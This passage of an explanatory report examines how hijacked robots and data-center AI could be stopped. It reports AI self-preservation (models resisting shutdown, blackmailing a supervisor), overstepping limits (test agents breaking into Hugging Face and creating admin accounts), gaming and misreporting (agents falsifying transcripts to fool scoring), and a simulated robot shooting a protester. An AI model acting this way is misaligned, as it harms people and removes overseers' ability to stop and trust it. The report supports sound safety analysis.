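The surest method would be to leave the restrictions in place, for example by restoring electricity but not the networks, or to replace all the affected equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts that governments would do either unless the damage had been close to existential. Hospitals, banks and companies would press governments to restart long before anyone could prove that no copy remained.

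Governments would therefore have to choose an acceptable risk and decide what to restore first. Starting with computers that cannot run the model would be safer. For a model that needs a terabyte of memory, these include nearly every household device, so restarting could go quickly outside the data centers. But if the model can run on a home computer, hardly anything would be safe to restore first.

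Stopping an accident may require none of this. If two trading programs get caught in a feedback loop, disconnecting them may stop it, and the operators can restart each one separately after fixing the fault.

### Software that takes over existing robots

R3 assumes that replacing a disabled robot means building another. An attacker might instead take over robots that people already own. This would combine the speed of software with the ability to act physically.

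In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids (*Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, IEEE Spectrum, 2025). A nearby attacker could gain complete control of a robot's software through the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up Wi-Fi. The researchers warned that a compromised robot could search for others within range and take them over without human help.

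The researchers told Unitree about the flaw in May and disclosed it publicly after the company stopped replying in July. Nine days after the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would soon send them to customers. The researchers' published demonstration only restarted a robot. Because of how the flaw works, one infected robot could infect another, but the researchers did not report infecting a real fleet.

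Bluetooth has a short range, so such a worm would spread only between robots that came near each other. An attack through the maker's servers would not be limited by distance. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a 2025 talk at a congress of the German hackers' association Chaos Computer Club, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao reported that a flaw in Unitree's cloud service let them take over any G1 connected to the internet.

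Researchers disclosed further flaws in Unitree robots in August 2026, but they had tested them on only two robots. The tests show that an attack can work, but they give little evidence of how many robots would be vulnerable in a fleet with different models and software versions.

These attacks weaken R3 but don't overturn it. If people destroy 100 hijacked robots, the attacker may be able to take over another 100 within minutes. But the attacker can't hijack more robots than are vulnerable, and each one is still in a particular place and has a limited battery. The attacker would also need an AI to direct them. A large model doesn't fit on a humanoid's onboard computer, so it would have to run on servers that people could look for separately.

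Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, advises owners to turn off Bluetooth and connect their robots only to isolated Wi-Fi networks. This blocks new infections but does not clean an infected robot. Makris warned that an attacker could plant software that loads whenever the robot starts and blocks updates. The maker then could not repair the robot remotely, and letting the battery run out would stop it only until somebody recharged it.

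A nearby robot could also reinfect a cleaned one if the flaw were still unfixed. In a warehouse with 50 robots, the safest course would be to switch them all off, then repair each one by hand before turning on its radio.

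## Systems that act against being stopped

Warehouse robots are easy to switch off if they don't resist. Resistance by the AI would make two premises less certain: that people can disable a robot where it stands (R2), and that owners or governments can cut off data-center AI (D2). Researchers have produced resistance to shutdown in software and on a robot. Its effect depends largely on whether the AI can access the mechanism that stops it.

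### Why an AI might avoid a halt

An AI might avoid a shutdown because being shut down would interrupt its task, even if it has no fear of death. For example, an agent that has to solve ten problems fails if someone halts it after the third. Staying switched on helps with almost any task, so agents with very different goals could all have a reason to resist.

Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 1 and an early shutdown at 0, and expects a shutdown with probability 0.5. If interfering would lower that probability to 0.1, its expected score would rise from 0.5 to 0.9. It would interfere unless doing so took more than 0.4 off that score. Designers could add a penalty for interfering, but Perez cites a proof that no finite penalty rules out interference in every case, so the order to stop would have to rank above every other goal.

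The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that this reasoning leaves a lot out. An agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and these could outweigh its reasons to stay on. A catastrophe would also set back many goals, so an agent with such goals has a reason to accept a shutdown that prevents one. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether real systems resist shutdown.

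### Palisade's software experiments

Palisade Research, the nonprofit behind the self-copying tests, has run the largest of these experiments. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 language models. Each model had to solve a series of math problems. Partway through, it was told that its next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a trial as resistance if the model managed to keep answering problems anyway.

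According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of trials. When the user's message told them to allow a shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 percent when the message made clear that it should comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2 percent only when the message put shutdown above every other instruction.

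Schlatter and colleagues also found that models were less likely to obey the shutdown instruction when it was in the system prompt, which is supposed to outrank anything the user types. A company would probably put the instruction there, since that is where companies usually write their standing rules for a model. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97 percent of trials, even when explicitly instructed not to.

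That figure describes the worst combination of model and wording. Thorstad points out that most of the 13 models showed little sign of stubborn resistance, that the study used only one kind of task, and that a model that kept solving math problems would have harmed nobody. The models he discusses date from 2025, and companies have since released much stronger ones.

### Google DeepMind's reply

In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, researchers argued that the models were confused about their instructions. The user had told them to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. The team ran a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 1,000 trials for each version:

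| What the researchers told the model | Trials in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about a shutdown | 7% |
| It must allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| Allowing a shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| It should shut down after finishing the task | 100% |

The 7 percent can't be compared with Palisade's results, because the team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to save work first. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 trials. Gemini's written reasoning supports the team's explanation. When Gemini failed to comply despite a warning, its reasoning usually raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle.

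Google DeepMind concluded that the experiment gives little evidence of a drive to survive, though it did not rule out a mild preference for staying on. A reader objected that an AI that resists shutdown to finish a task is already reasoning in the way safety researchers have warned about, even if a clear order can override it. One of the researchers replied that a reason tied to one task is much weaker evidence than a general tendency to avoid shutdown.

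A system's motive for resisting affects the remedy, since clearer instructions are easy to write, though it makes no difference to someone whose stop command has just failed. But whoever writes the instructions has to foresee the conflict, and even 1,000 trials without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 percent. If a company used such an instruction to stop 100,000 copies, as many as 300 might not comply.

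Palisade's later results mostly support this reply, since clearer wording sharply reduced resistance. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own setup and found it less effective than DeepMind's wording, so part of the disagreement is due to phrasing. Still, Grok 4 resisted in 2 percent of trials under Palisade's strongest instruction, and DeepMind did not test that model. Ambiguity probably explains most of the resistance, and the rest varies by model.

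### The robot dog

Palisade Research then tested the same idea with a robot dog, as described in its *Technical Report*. A language model controlled the robot and had to patrol a room, which it saw through the robot's camera. The room contained a large red button labeled "DOG SHUTDOWN". Pressing it would shut the robot down at its next action. The button worked through software that the model could change, instead of cutting the current to the motors.

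In 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation, the model saw a person press the button and acted to prevent the shutdown. An explicit instruction to allow the shutdown made this less common in simulation but did not eliminate it. Ten physical trials are too few to show that the model is less likely to resist shutdown on the real robot, because 3 in 10 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent.

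Other work suggests that tests in text are a poor guide to how a model will behave in a robot. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when they only described what they would do, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, and none of the results they highlight concerns a shutdown. But a model that obeys a written stop order might also fail to understand that a person waving at its robot wants it to stop.

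### Resistance in ordinary scenarios

Palisade deliberately made the task conflict with the shutdown. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested 21 agents for misbehavior in realistic scenarios with no malicious request, such as one in which an AI summarizes patient records in a crowded hospital. Language models generated the scenarios and judged the agents' reasoning and actions, and people checked the judgments.

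Perez reports a misbehavior rate of 15.8 percent when the motive was resisting shutdown, among the lowest of the motives in the study, compared with 26 percent for minimizing effort. He contrasts the 15.8 percent with rates of 79 to 97 percent for leading models in scenarios researchers had engineered to pressure them.

Some of this gap may come from how the studies measured resistance. Palisade checked whether a model kept running, whereas Chen and colleagues relied on a judgment of whether its behavior was risky. Neither study shows how often deployed systems resist, and Perez says nobody has real-world rates. Even so, 15.8 percent would be far too high for a safety device.

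Perez thinks gradual drift is more common than open resistance and gives people more time to act. In one study he cites, a simple monitor caught about 95 percent of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test of their hacking ability, not to avoid a shutdown, when they got around the controls that should have contained them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that some of the test's tasks may have had no solution. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93 percent came from a group that none of the company's models had ever solved.

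OpenAI let two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a scientist from the safety group Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test was scored, even though they recognized that it was outside their task.

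Combining the investigators' findings with OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

- **July 5:** OpenAI took the service that agents were using to communicate offline and revoked their credentials. It resumed testing on July 7, and by July 8 agents were communicating again.
- **July 11–13:** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.
- **July 16:** Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it.
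- **July 19:** A security alert about unusual activity involving credentials led OpenAI to begin stopping the tests.
- **July 20:** OpenAI connected its own agents to the intrusion.
- **July 25:** OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.
- **July 29:** It shut down one more version from the same family of models, which it had found later.

Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion. They could protect Hugging Face's systems but could not halt agents running at OpenAI, which attacked OpenAI's internal network until July 19. It is also unclear how much the defenders contributed to the attack's decline. Many of the agents' runs had ended by the morning of July 12, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why.

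The attack was traced four days after Hugging Face announced it and nine days after the first break-in. According to Fortune (2026), the announcement described "tens of thousands of automated actions", which suggested that software was responsible but didn't show who owned it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and, in its own investigation, had found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

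The delay is a problem for D2. OpenAI owned the agents and could stop them, but for more than a week it did not know that they were attacking another company. Someone who finds a strange robot in a building can look for a maker's name or serial number. Safeguards on AI models had also hindered Hugging Face's attempt to investigate, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026).

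Ending the agents' runs was not enough either. On July 19, agents using a different model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. The next day, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Whoever stops an agent therefore also has to remove the access it created, or the next agent may use it.

People also need reliable records to decide whether to stop a system. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some of the recorded actions in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. These were small tests meant to fool the automated scoring, but the investigators could not rule out subtler falsification. They also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

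The test ran without many of the usual safeguards, so it was not typical of how people use OpenAI's products. OpenAI later found that its standard ChatGPT setup could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test. Some agents refused to take part when they saw what the others were doing.

### Stops inside and outside a system's reach

Perez concludes from the experiments that a stop must rest on controls that the agent cannot alter, disable or get around. Both robots and data-center AI can have such controls, and both can lack them:

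| | Within the AI's reach | Outside the AI's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | A button that sends a request to software the AI can change | A separate circuit that cuts power to the motors |
| Data-center AI | A setting that the agent's own account can change | An account or power switch that only other people control |

Palisade's red button was a physical object, but the model still had access to the stop mechanism itself. An operator's control panel can be entirely software and still be secure from the model if no program acting for the model can access it. A robot's circuit does have the advantage that it can be too simple to hack, whereas the software around a data-center agent may contain undiscovered flaws. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent more incidents like the one at Hugging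 Face.

Some researchers therefore want to build AI that accepts being stopped. Perez describes a proposal by Vincent Conitzer for an AI whose main goal is to be switched off. A weak system could not achieve this and would do useful work instead, while one strong enough to escape its controls would shut itself down. The plan works only if developers then build nothing stronger. Thorstad argues that existing technical solutions to the shutdown problem make models perform considerably worse, which gives companies a reason not to use them.

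### A robot that sees a hand reach for the button

Suppose a humanoid has a button on its back that cuts the motor current through a circuit its software can't override. Pressing the button stops the robot, but a robot with cameras can see someone reaching for the button and prevent the press by stepping away, turning around or pushing the person's arm aside.

Some models will use force against a person who is in the way. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026), models controlled a simulated delivery robot that carried a gun. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the warehouse entrance in 21 of 30 runs, then carried on with the delivery. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's Astra 6.2 never shot anyone. The protester was not trying to switch the robot off, so the experiment did not measure shutdown resistance, but it suggests that the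 danger of trying to switch a robot off could depend on which model controls it.

A remote stop lets people stay out of the robot's reach. The safest kind would send a constant signal to a separate receiver on the robot, which would cut the motor current whenever the signal ceased. The robot could not prevent a stop by blocking the signal, because that would also cut the current. It might still grab the remote control from its operator, so a second person should have one out of sight.

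With this design, every lost signal would stop the robot, and a two-legged one might fall on someone. Anyone with a jammer could also stop it. A factory could accept these risks more easily than a company whose robots walk among crowds.

### An agent that holds its operator's credentials

Suppose a company gives an agent administrator credentials to manage its cloud account. The controls for stopping the agent are outside the model, in the account's settings, but the agent can change those settings. It could restart copies that staff had shut down or create new accounts for itself.

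The company would then have to ask its cloud provider to suspend the whole account. Split ownership makes it harder to coordinate a stop at several sites, but it helps here because an agent with the company's credentials does not automatically have the provider's. A company can also prepare by keeping one account that no agent can use and that can cancel all the others. Neither step would stop a copy the agent had already installed elsewhere.

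An agent in a data center may be able to read about a shutdown in advance, though it cannot see a hand reaching for a switch. In an experiment by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 had access to a fictional company's emails. The emails showed that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair, and the model threatened to reveal the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. Perez reports that leading models resorted to blackmail in 79 to 96 percent of runs. A stop circuit or protected account cannot prevent this, because the AI is pressuring the person who has to use it. Staff should keep shutdown plans where the agent cannot read them, and more than one staff member should be able to order a shutdown.

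If the AI resists, a robot with an independent power cutoff that people can trigger from a distance is easier to halt than an agent with administrator credentials. But an agent without them is probably easier to halt than a robot whose only stop button is on its body, because the robot could physically keep people away from the button. When a robot's AI runs on a server, cutting the motor current disables the body but leaves the AI running. If that AI also directs other robots or has access to the company's accounts, the operator has to stop it at the server too.

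## Supply chains and human upkeep

If nobody can shut down an AI at its servers, people may still be able to cut off the supplies those servers need. Premise D3 is that data-center AI cannot continue without grid power, networks and human upkeep. Robots also depend on people, since they wear out and human workers staff the factories that make their parts. How long either system would last depends on what people withhold. Either system may stop within hours without electricity, but could run for years without new chips.

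### The AI chip supply chain

A few factories make virtually all high-end AI chips, and Barnett notes that a handful of suppliers provide their most specialized inputs. One is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly enough to keep it busy. Another is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and the blogger dnhkng writes in *Silicon Leash* that it spent 17 years and more than €6 billion developing the technology. Chip factories also need millions of gallons of ultrapure water a day and hundreds of specialty chemicals from dozens of countries.

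A country that lost access to this chain could not quickly build another, because new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature. Barnett and colleagues therefore propose a moratorium on producing new AI chips. Advanced chip factories are expensive, large and fragile, and rival governments could use satellite images and electricity readings to check that they were idle. Existing chips would keep running, but the team thinks the moratorium might still delay dangerous AI by decades if governments acted early enough.

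### The robot supply chain

The parts in robots are more ordinary. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, compares the world's output of each part with the number a robot needs, and finds that cameras, bearings and batteries are plentiful. The scarcest part is the precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 of them. The design analyzed in the paper includes six planetary reducers, and manufacturers make about 3 million of those a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no other industry bought any. That is about 30 times the number of humanoids built in 2025.

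Withholding reducers would gain much less time than withholding EUV machines. Reducers need precision measured in micrometers, not nanometers, and factories can make them without clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030.

Export controls on rare-earth magnets have already delayed production of a humanoid robot. The magnets make motors strong for their size, and China produces about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025, China began requiring licenses to export several rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Elon Musk told Tesla's investors that month that the controls had affected production of the company's Optimus humanoid. The controls did not affect robots that Tesla had already built.

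China also assembles most humanoids. Gizchina's *China’s Humanoid Robot Production Set for Massive 94% Growth in 2025* (2026) cites an estimate by the research firm TrendForce that the Chinese companies Unitree and AgiBot would together account for nearly 80 percent of shipments. But Unitree's H2 Plus uses Intel and Nvidia processors, so the United States could withhold a part as well. Either country could disrupt the other's production, but neither alone could easily end production everywhere.

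### How long installed chips last

Suppose that people stop making AI chips and never repair the ones in use. If each chip fails at a constant rate *f* per year, the number still working after *t* years is

N(t) = N₀e^(−ft)

where N₀ is the number at the start. Half the chips are gone after about 0.69/*f* years.

Measuring *f* is difficult. The longest public record comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) reports that 4,220 of 19,319 chips, or about 22 percent, failed at least once. The count includes memory errors, so some of those chips kept working afterward. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) finds many more failures in an older batch of Titan's chips than in a newer one.

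Cooling also affected how long the chips lasted. Cold air entered Titan's cabinets from below, and over 95 percent of the chips in the bottom section survived three years, according to Sean Goedecke's blog post *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*. After six years, survival in that section ranged from above 90 percent in the lowest positions to just over 60 percent in the highest.

Newer chips run hotter and may fail more often. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* cites an annual failure rate of 9 percent from a Meta study of its Llama model. There is much weaker evidence for the common claim that AI chips last three years at most. Goedecke traced it to an anonymous interviewee, and notes that in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said the company had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began making in 2020.

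Operators also report far higher rates, but many of the failures they count are temporary. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates at IBM of 2 to 5 percent a month, with many of the failures requiring vendor repair. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta training job with 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, 78 percent of them due to hardware. At that rate, half the servers would have been gone in about a year if each hardware interruption had destroyed one.

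*Fast Recovery for LLM Serving via Decoupled Device Memory Lifetime in Dynamo* (Saereesitthipitak, Feigin and colleagues, 2026) reports that copies of AI models on an Nvidia cluster of 918 chips restarted 5,762 times in 18 weeks, but only three episodes required anyone to reset a chip. Other operators had more persistent failures. *Leto* (2026) cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved only 22.7 percent of failures, and a smaller study in which it resolved 73 percent.

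The table applies the formula to four of these rates, as if every failure were permanent:

| Source of the rate | *f* per year | Working after 1 year | Working after 5 years | Half gone after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan's bottom section, first three years (Goedecke) | 0.017 | 98% | 92% | 41 years |
| Meta's Llama study (Gulf News) | 0.094 | 91% | 62% | 7 years |
| IBM, 2% a month (*ReviveMoE*) | 0.24 | 78% | 30% | 3 years |
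| IBM, 5% a month (*ReviveMoE*) | 0.62 | 54% | 5% | 1 year |

The 41 years should not be taken literally, because the formula ignores aging and no AI chip has run that long. AI Impacts, a research group, puts a chip's lifetime at about five to seven years.

A chip embargo would be valuable even if existing chips failed slowly. In the forecast cited by Barnett and colleagues, the world's AI computing power grows tenfold in two years. With no new chips and a 9 percent annual failure rate, 83 percent of the original computing power would remain after two years, about a twelfth of the forecast amount. But a rogue AI that needed only a few chips could keep running throughout the embargo.

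### When one part stops many machines

*HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's AI servers, each of which has more than 100 replaceable parts. When one part fails, the whole server stops, even if its chips still work.

Suppose each server holds eight chips that fail independently at the Llama rate, and one failed chip stops the whole server. The server then fails at eight times that rate, or about 0.75 times a year. Without repairs, half the servers would be down after 11 months, although only about 8 percent of the chips would have failed. Counting failures of other parts would shorten this time. A failed cooling system or transformer could also stop thousands of servers on the same day, which average failure rates do not show.

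Without technicians, large training runs would be disrupted first. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 chips has a failure every 18 minutes. With the usual method, every chip must wait up to 10 minutes for a restart, which leaves 44 percent of the time for useful work. Their method restarts only the affected group of chips and raises this to 80 percent. A finished model is much less vulnerable to failures, because each copy needs only a few chips and the other copies keep working when one fails. Withdrawing technicians would therefore probably end the training of new models long before it stopped the last copy of an existing one.

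AI already does part of the technicians' job. Google's system, which had run for six months on more than 50 clusters, identifies the faulty part and prescribes a repair. It cut downtime for machines with graphics chips by 18.3 percent. A person still has to remove, reconnect or replace the part, and expert technicians take over when repeated repairs fail.

### Electricity and the people who supply it

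Cutting off electricity stops a data center much faster than waiting for its chips to fail. A model can move to another country as a file, but *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* points out that a site drawing hundreds of megawatts cannot. Such a site needs land, cooling, transformers, substations and a grid connection. If a utility disconnects it, it can run only until its backup power runs out.

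It is less clear what would happen if people stopped coming to work. Informal estimates of how long electricity would last range from days for the grid as a whole to weeks or months for some nuclear and hydroelectric plants. Solar panels could last longer. Nobody has tested this on a national grid.

Pandemic research gives some idea of how many people are involved. *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics* (Mulhall, Ozbek et al., 2025) estimates that up to about 45 million US workers must be on site for society to function, and warns that shortages in one sector could cause failures in others. About 28 million of the 45 million work in farming and healthcare. Machines depend on these sectors indirectly, because the people who maintain them need food and medicine.

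D3 is therefore true today, but dependence on people does not by itself give people control. Power-plant workers may not know which data center is running a rogue AI, and they have families who need the electricity. An AI with access to money could also keep paying its suppliers. To use this dependence to stop an AI, people need a way to find the right site and to agree to stop serving it.

### How long robots would last

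A single robot runs out of power sooner than a data center with generators, but it can look for another outlet. If it finds one, wear limits how long it can keep running. For example, a robot whose battery runs for three hours per charge and lasts 1,000 charges would need a new battery after about four months of working around the clock.

Public data on robot breakdowns are too sparse for a table like the one for chips. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion with Ajeya Cotra of METR, the journalist Timothy B. Lee imagines a robot that works for a week before an elbow motor wears out. If robots lasted a week on average and nobody repaired them, about 1 percent of a fleet would still work after a month. If they lasted two years on average, 61 percent would still work after one year and 8 percent after five. The average lifespan of current humanoids could fall between one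 week and two years or outside that range. Robots probably wear out faster than chips because they have many moving parts under load.

### The argument that robots would make AI self-sufficient

Robots and data-center AI could also maintain each other. In January 2026 Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, defined a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The argument that robots could bring this about has three premises:

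1. AI without bodies depends on people for electricity, repairs and new hardware.
2. Sufficiently capable robots could do that work.
3. Industry could build enough of these robots, which could then help to build more.

If all three are true, robots would remove the main limit on data-center AI, and D3 would become false.

Few dispute that AI currently depends on human upkeep. Cotra guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. The Sociable, an online magazine, reports that RAND listed four things an AI would need to threaten humanity with extinction, including the ability to operate without human maintainers.

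An AI would not need full self-sufficiency to escape a shutdown, though. Cotra thinks AI systems could take control while people still did essential physical work, under coercion or by choice. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes an intermediate step in which superintelligent AI coaches unskilled workers through construction tasks over their phones. An AI with electricity, spare parts and robots able to fit them could also survive for years without making new chips, by using those already installed until they wore out.

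### Dexterity and durability

Lee objects to the second premise mainly because he thinks robots are far from matching the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it. The gap matters in a data center, where many repairs consist of unplugging a part and plugging it back in.

Cotra suspects that software limits robots more than their bodies do. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, agrees in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He points out that people have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and that amputees farm and weld with simple two-fingered hooks. Engineers could also redesign the work to suit robots, for example by making data centers easier for robots to repair, with larger connectors and more space around them.

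These examples show that skilled control can make up for crude hands in some jobs, but each machine had a human operator. They are weaker evidence that an AI could do the same, especially in the many jobs for which nobody has built a manipulator.

Lee's other concern, durability, is harder to answer with better software. A fleet stops growing when annual breakdowns equal annual production, so its size settles at production divided by *f*, the number of breakdowns per robot per year. Producing 500,000 humanoids a year would sustain a fleet of 1 million if each robot lasted two years, but fewer than 10,000 if each lasted a week. Repairs would help, but other robots would have to make them. Lee accepts that frequent breakdowns would not matter much if an AI needed only a thousand bodies, but he thinks it would need the equivalent of tens of millions of people.

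### The breadth of the industrial base

Keeping servers running indefinitely requires mines, chemical plants, power stations and transport as well as chip factories. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, restarting the factories might take decades, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down.

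Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this knowledge by then, because automating chip production would be profitable. She also expects AI to get better at learning unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. A machine economy might not need to copy today's supply chain. It could make chips with electron beams, which need simpler equipment than EUV light but are slower, so it would have to build enormous factories.

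Binder argues that a few jobs that resist automation would not hold back growth much. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labor. This is a good reply to doubts that the economy could grow quickly, but it does not help an AI that wants to do without people. If the remaining task is essential, the people who do it can still stop the system by refusing.

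Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

### How fast robot production could grow

Denain and Rivière estimate what factories could achieve if demand for robots surged at the end of 2027:

| Type | Built in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Achievable yearly rate by end of 2030 | Higher but plausible rate |
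|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

They consider the six-month doubling time for humanoids unreliable, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China with unlimited funding, and usually two years or more in Western countries. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require around 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with about 40,000 workers to build them and 40,000 to 120,000 to run them. These estimates assume that people, rather than other robots, do the building.

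Binder models what happens once robots can do all the work. Using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, he calculates that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. *The Industrial Explosion* tentatively estimates a similar doubling time for self-replicating robots. The world's robot population most recently took six years to double.

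Growth would be slower at first. Binder expects the whole economy to take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation to take about four. His model also starts from AI that can do any remote job a person can, and he says current systems are not close to that. So even on his assumptions, the new robots would still depend on human workers and existing factories for some years.

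During those years, companies and governments would decide which jobs to give to robots. Cotra points out that AI capable of running the whole supply chain would not be self-sufficient if people still built and maintained the power plants. She expects companies to automate these jobs as soon as they can, because it would be faster and cheaper. Keeping people in a few essential jobs would preserve D3 but reduce efficiency somewhat. If robots did take over these jobs, people could still try to disable the ones that maintain a data center, but they would be relying on R2 instead of D3.

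## How the balance shifts as robots and computing power spread

Robots may be decades away from keeping AI running without people, but the spread of robots and computing power is already changing how hard it is to stop robots and data-center AI. Premise R1 will stay true, because any one robot is in one place, but it helps less when people have to find a million robots in a million places. Premise D1, that data-center AI runs at few sites with known owners, could become false, because people can download some very capable models and run them on their own machines.

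### Models that anyone can download

In June 2026 a single order to Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 everywhere. On November 4 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has a higher overall benchmark score. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) notes that users can run it independently.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared each major downloadable model with the first public closed model to reach its score. On December 3, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American downloadable model, was 177 days behind Fable 5. So within six months of Fable's withdrawal, people could download two models of similar overall strength to Fable's, one of them from Amazon, whose researchers had reported the way around Fable's safeguards.

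Moonshot and Amazon cannot withdraw their models now because they cannot delete other people's copies. A government that stops a closed model may therefore have only three to six months before people can download a comparable one, unless it also prevents companies from publishing one.

The lag has been fairly steady. Raschka found 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average of four months in early 2026. The true lag is longer if AI companies reached the same scores earlier with private models, as they may have. A downloadable model that matches Fable overall may also be weaker at the hacking that worried officials.

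### The hardware needed to run them

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists 2.8 trillion parameters. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at full precision. Compressing each parameter to 4 bits reduces this to about 1.4 terabytes, still far too much for a consumer graphics card. The chip maker AMD ran the previous model, Kimi K3, whose weights take up 1.56 terabytes, on eight data-center chips. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so its compressed form probably needs similar hardware.

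A university or a small company can own or rent such a machine. Most copies of K3.1 Pro therefore probably run in data centers, but many different customers control them.

Smaller models need much less computing power. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. If that lag still holds, a home computer will be able to run a model as strong as Fable 5 by June 2027. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be longer.

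Barnett and colleagues think a rogue AI that runs only in data centers would be relatively straightforward to shut down, technically. If it has spread widely over personal computers, they are unsure whether anyone could shut it down. Investigators might trace some copies through their internet addresses, but the AI could be running on thousands of hijacked home computers without their owners' knowledge. The team also suggests slowing the spread beforehand with identity checks at cloud providers, financial services and online job sites.

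### Training over ordinary internet connections

Training a leading model still takes tens of thousands of chips, and developers usually keep them close together because the chips exchange data at every step. If developers could train such a model on scattered machines, D1 would fail for training too.

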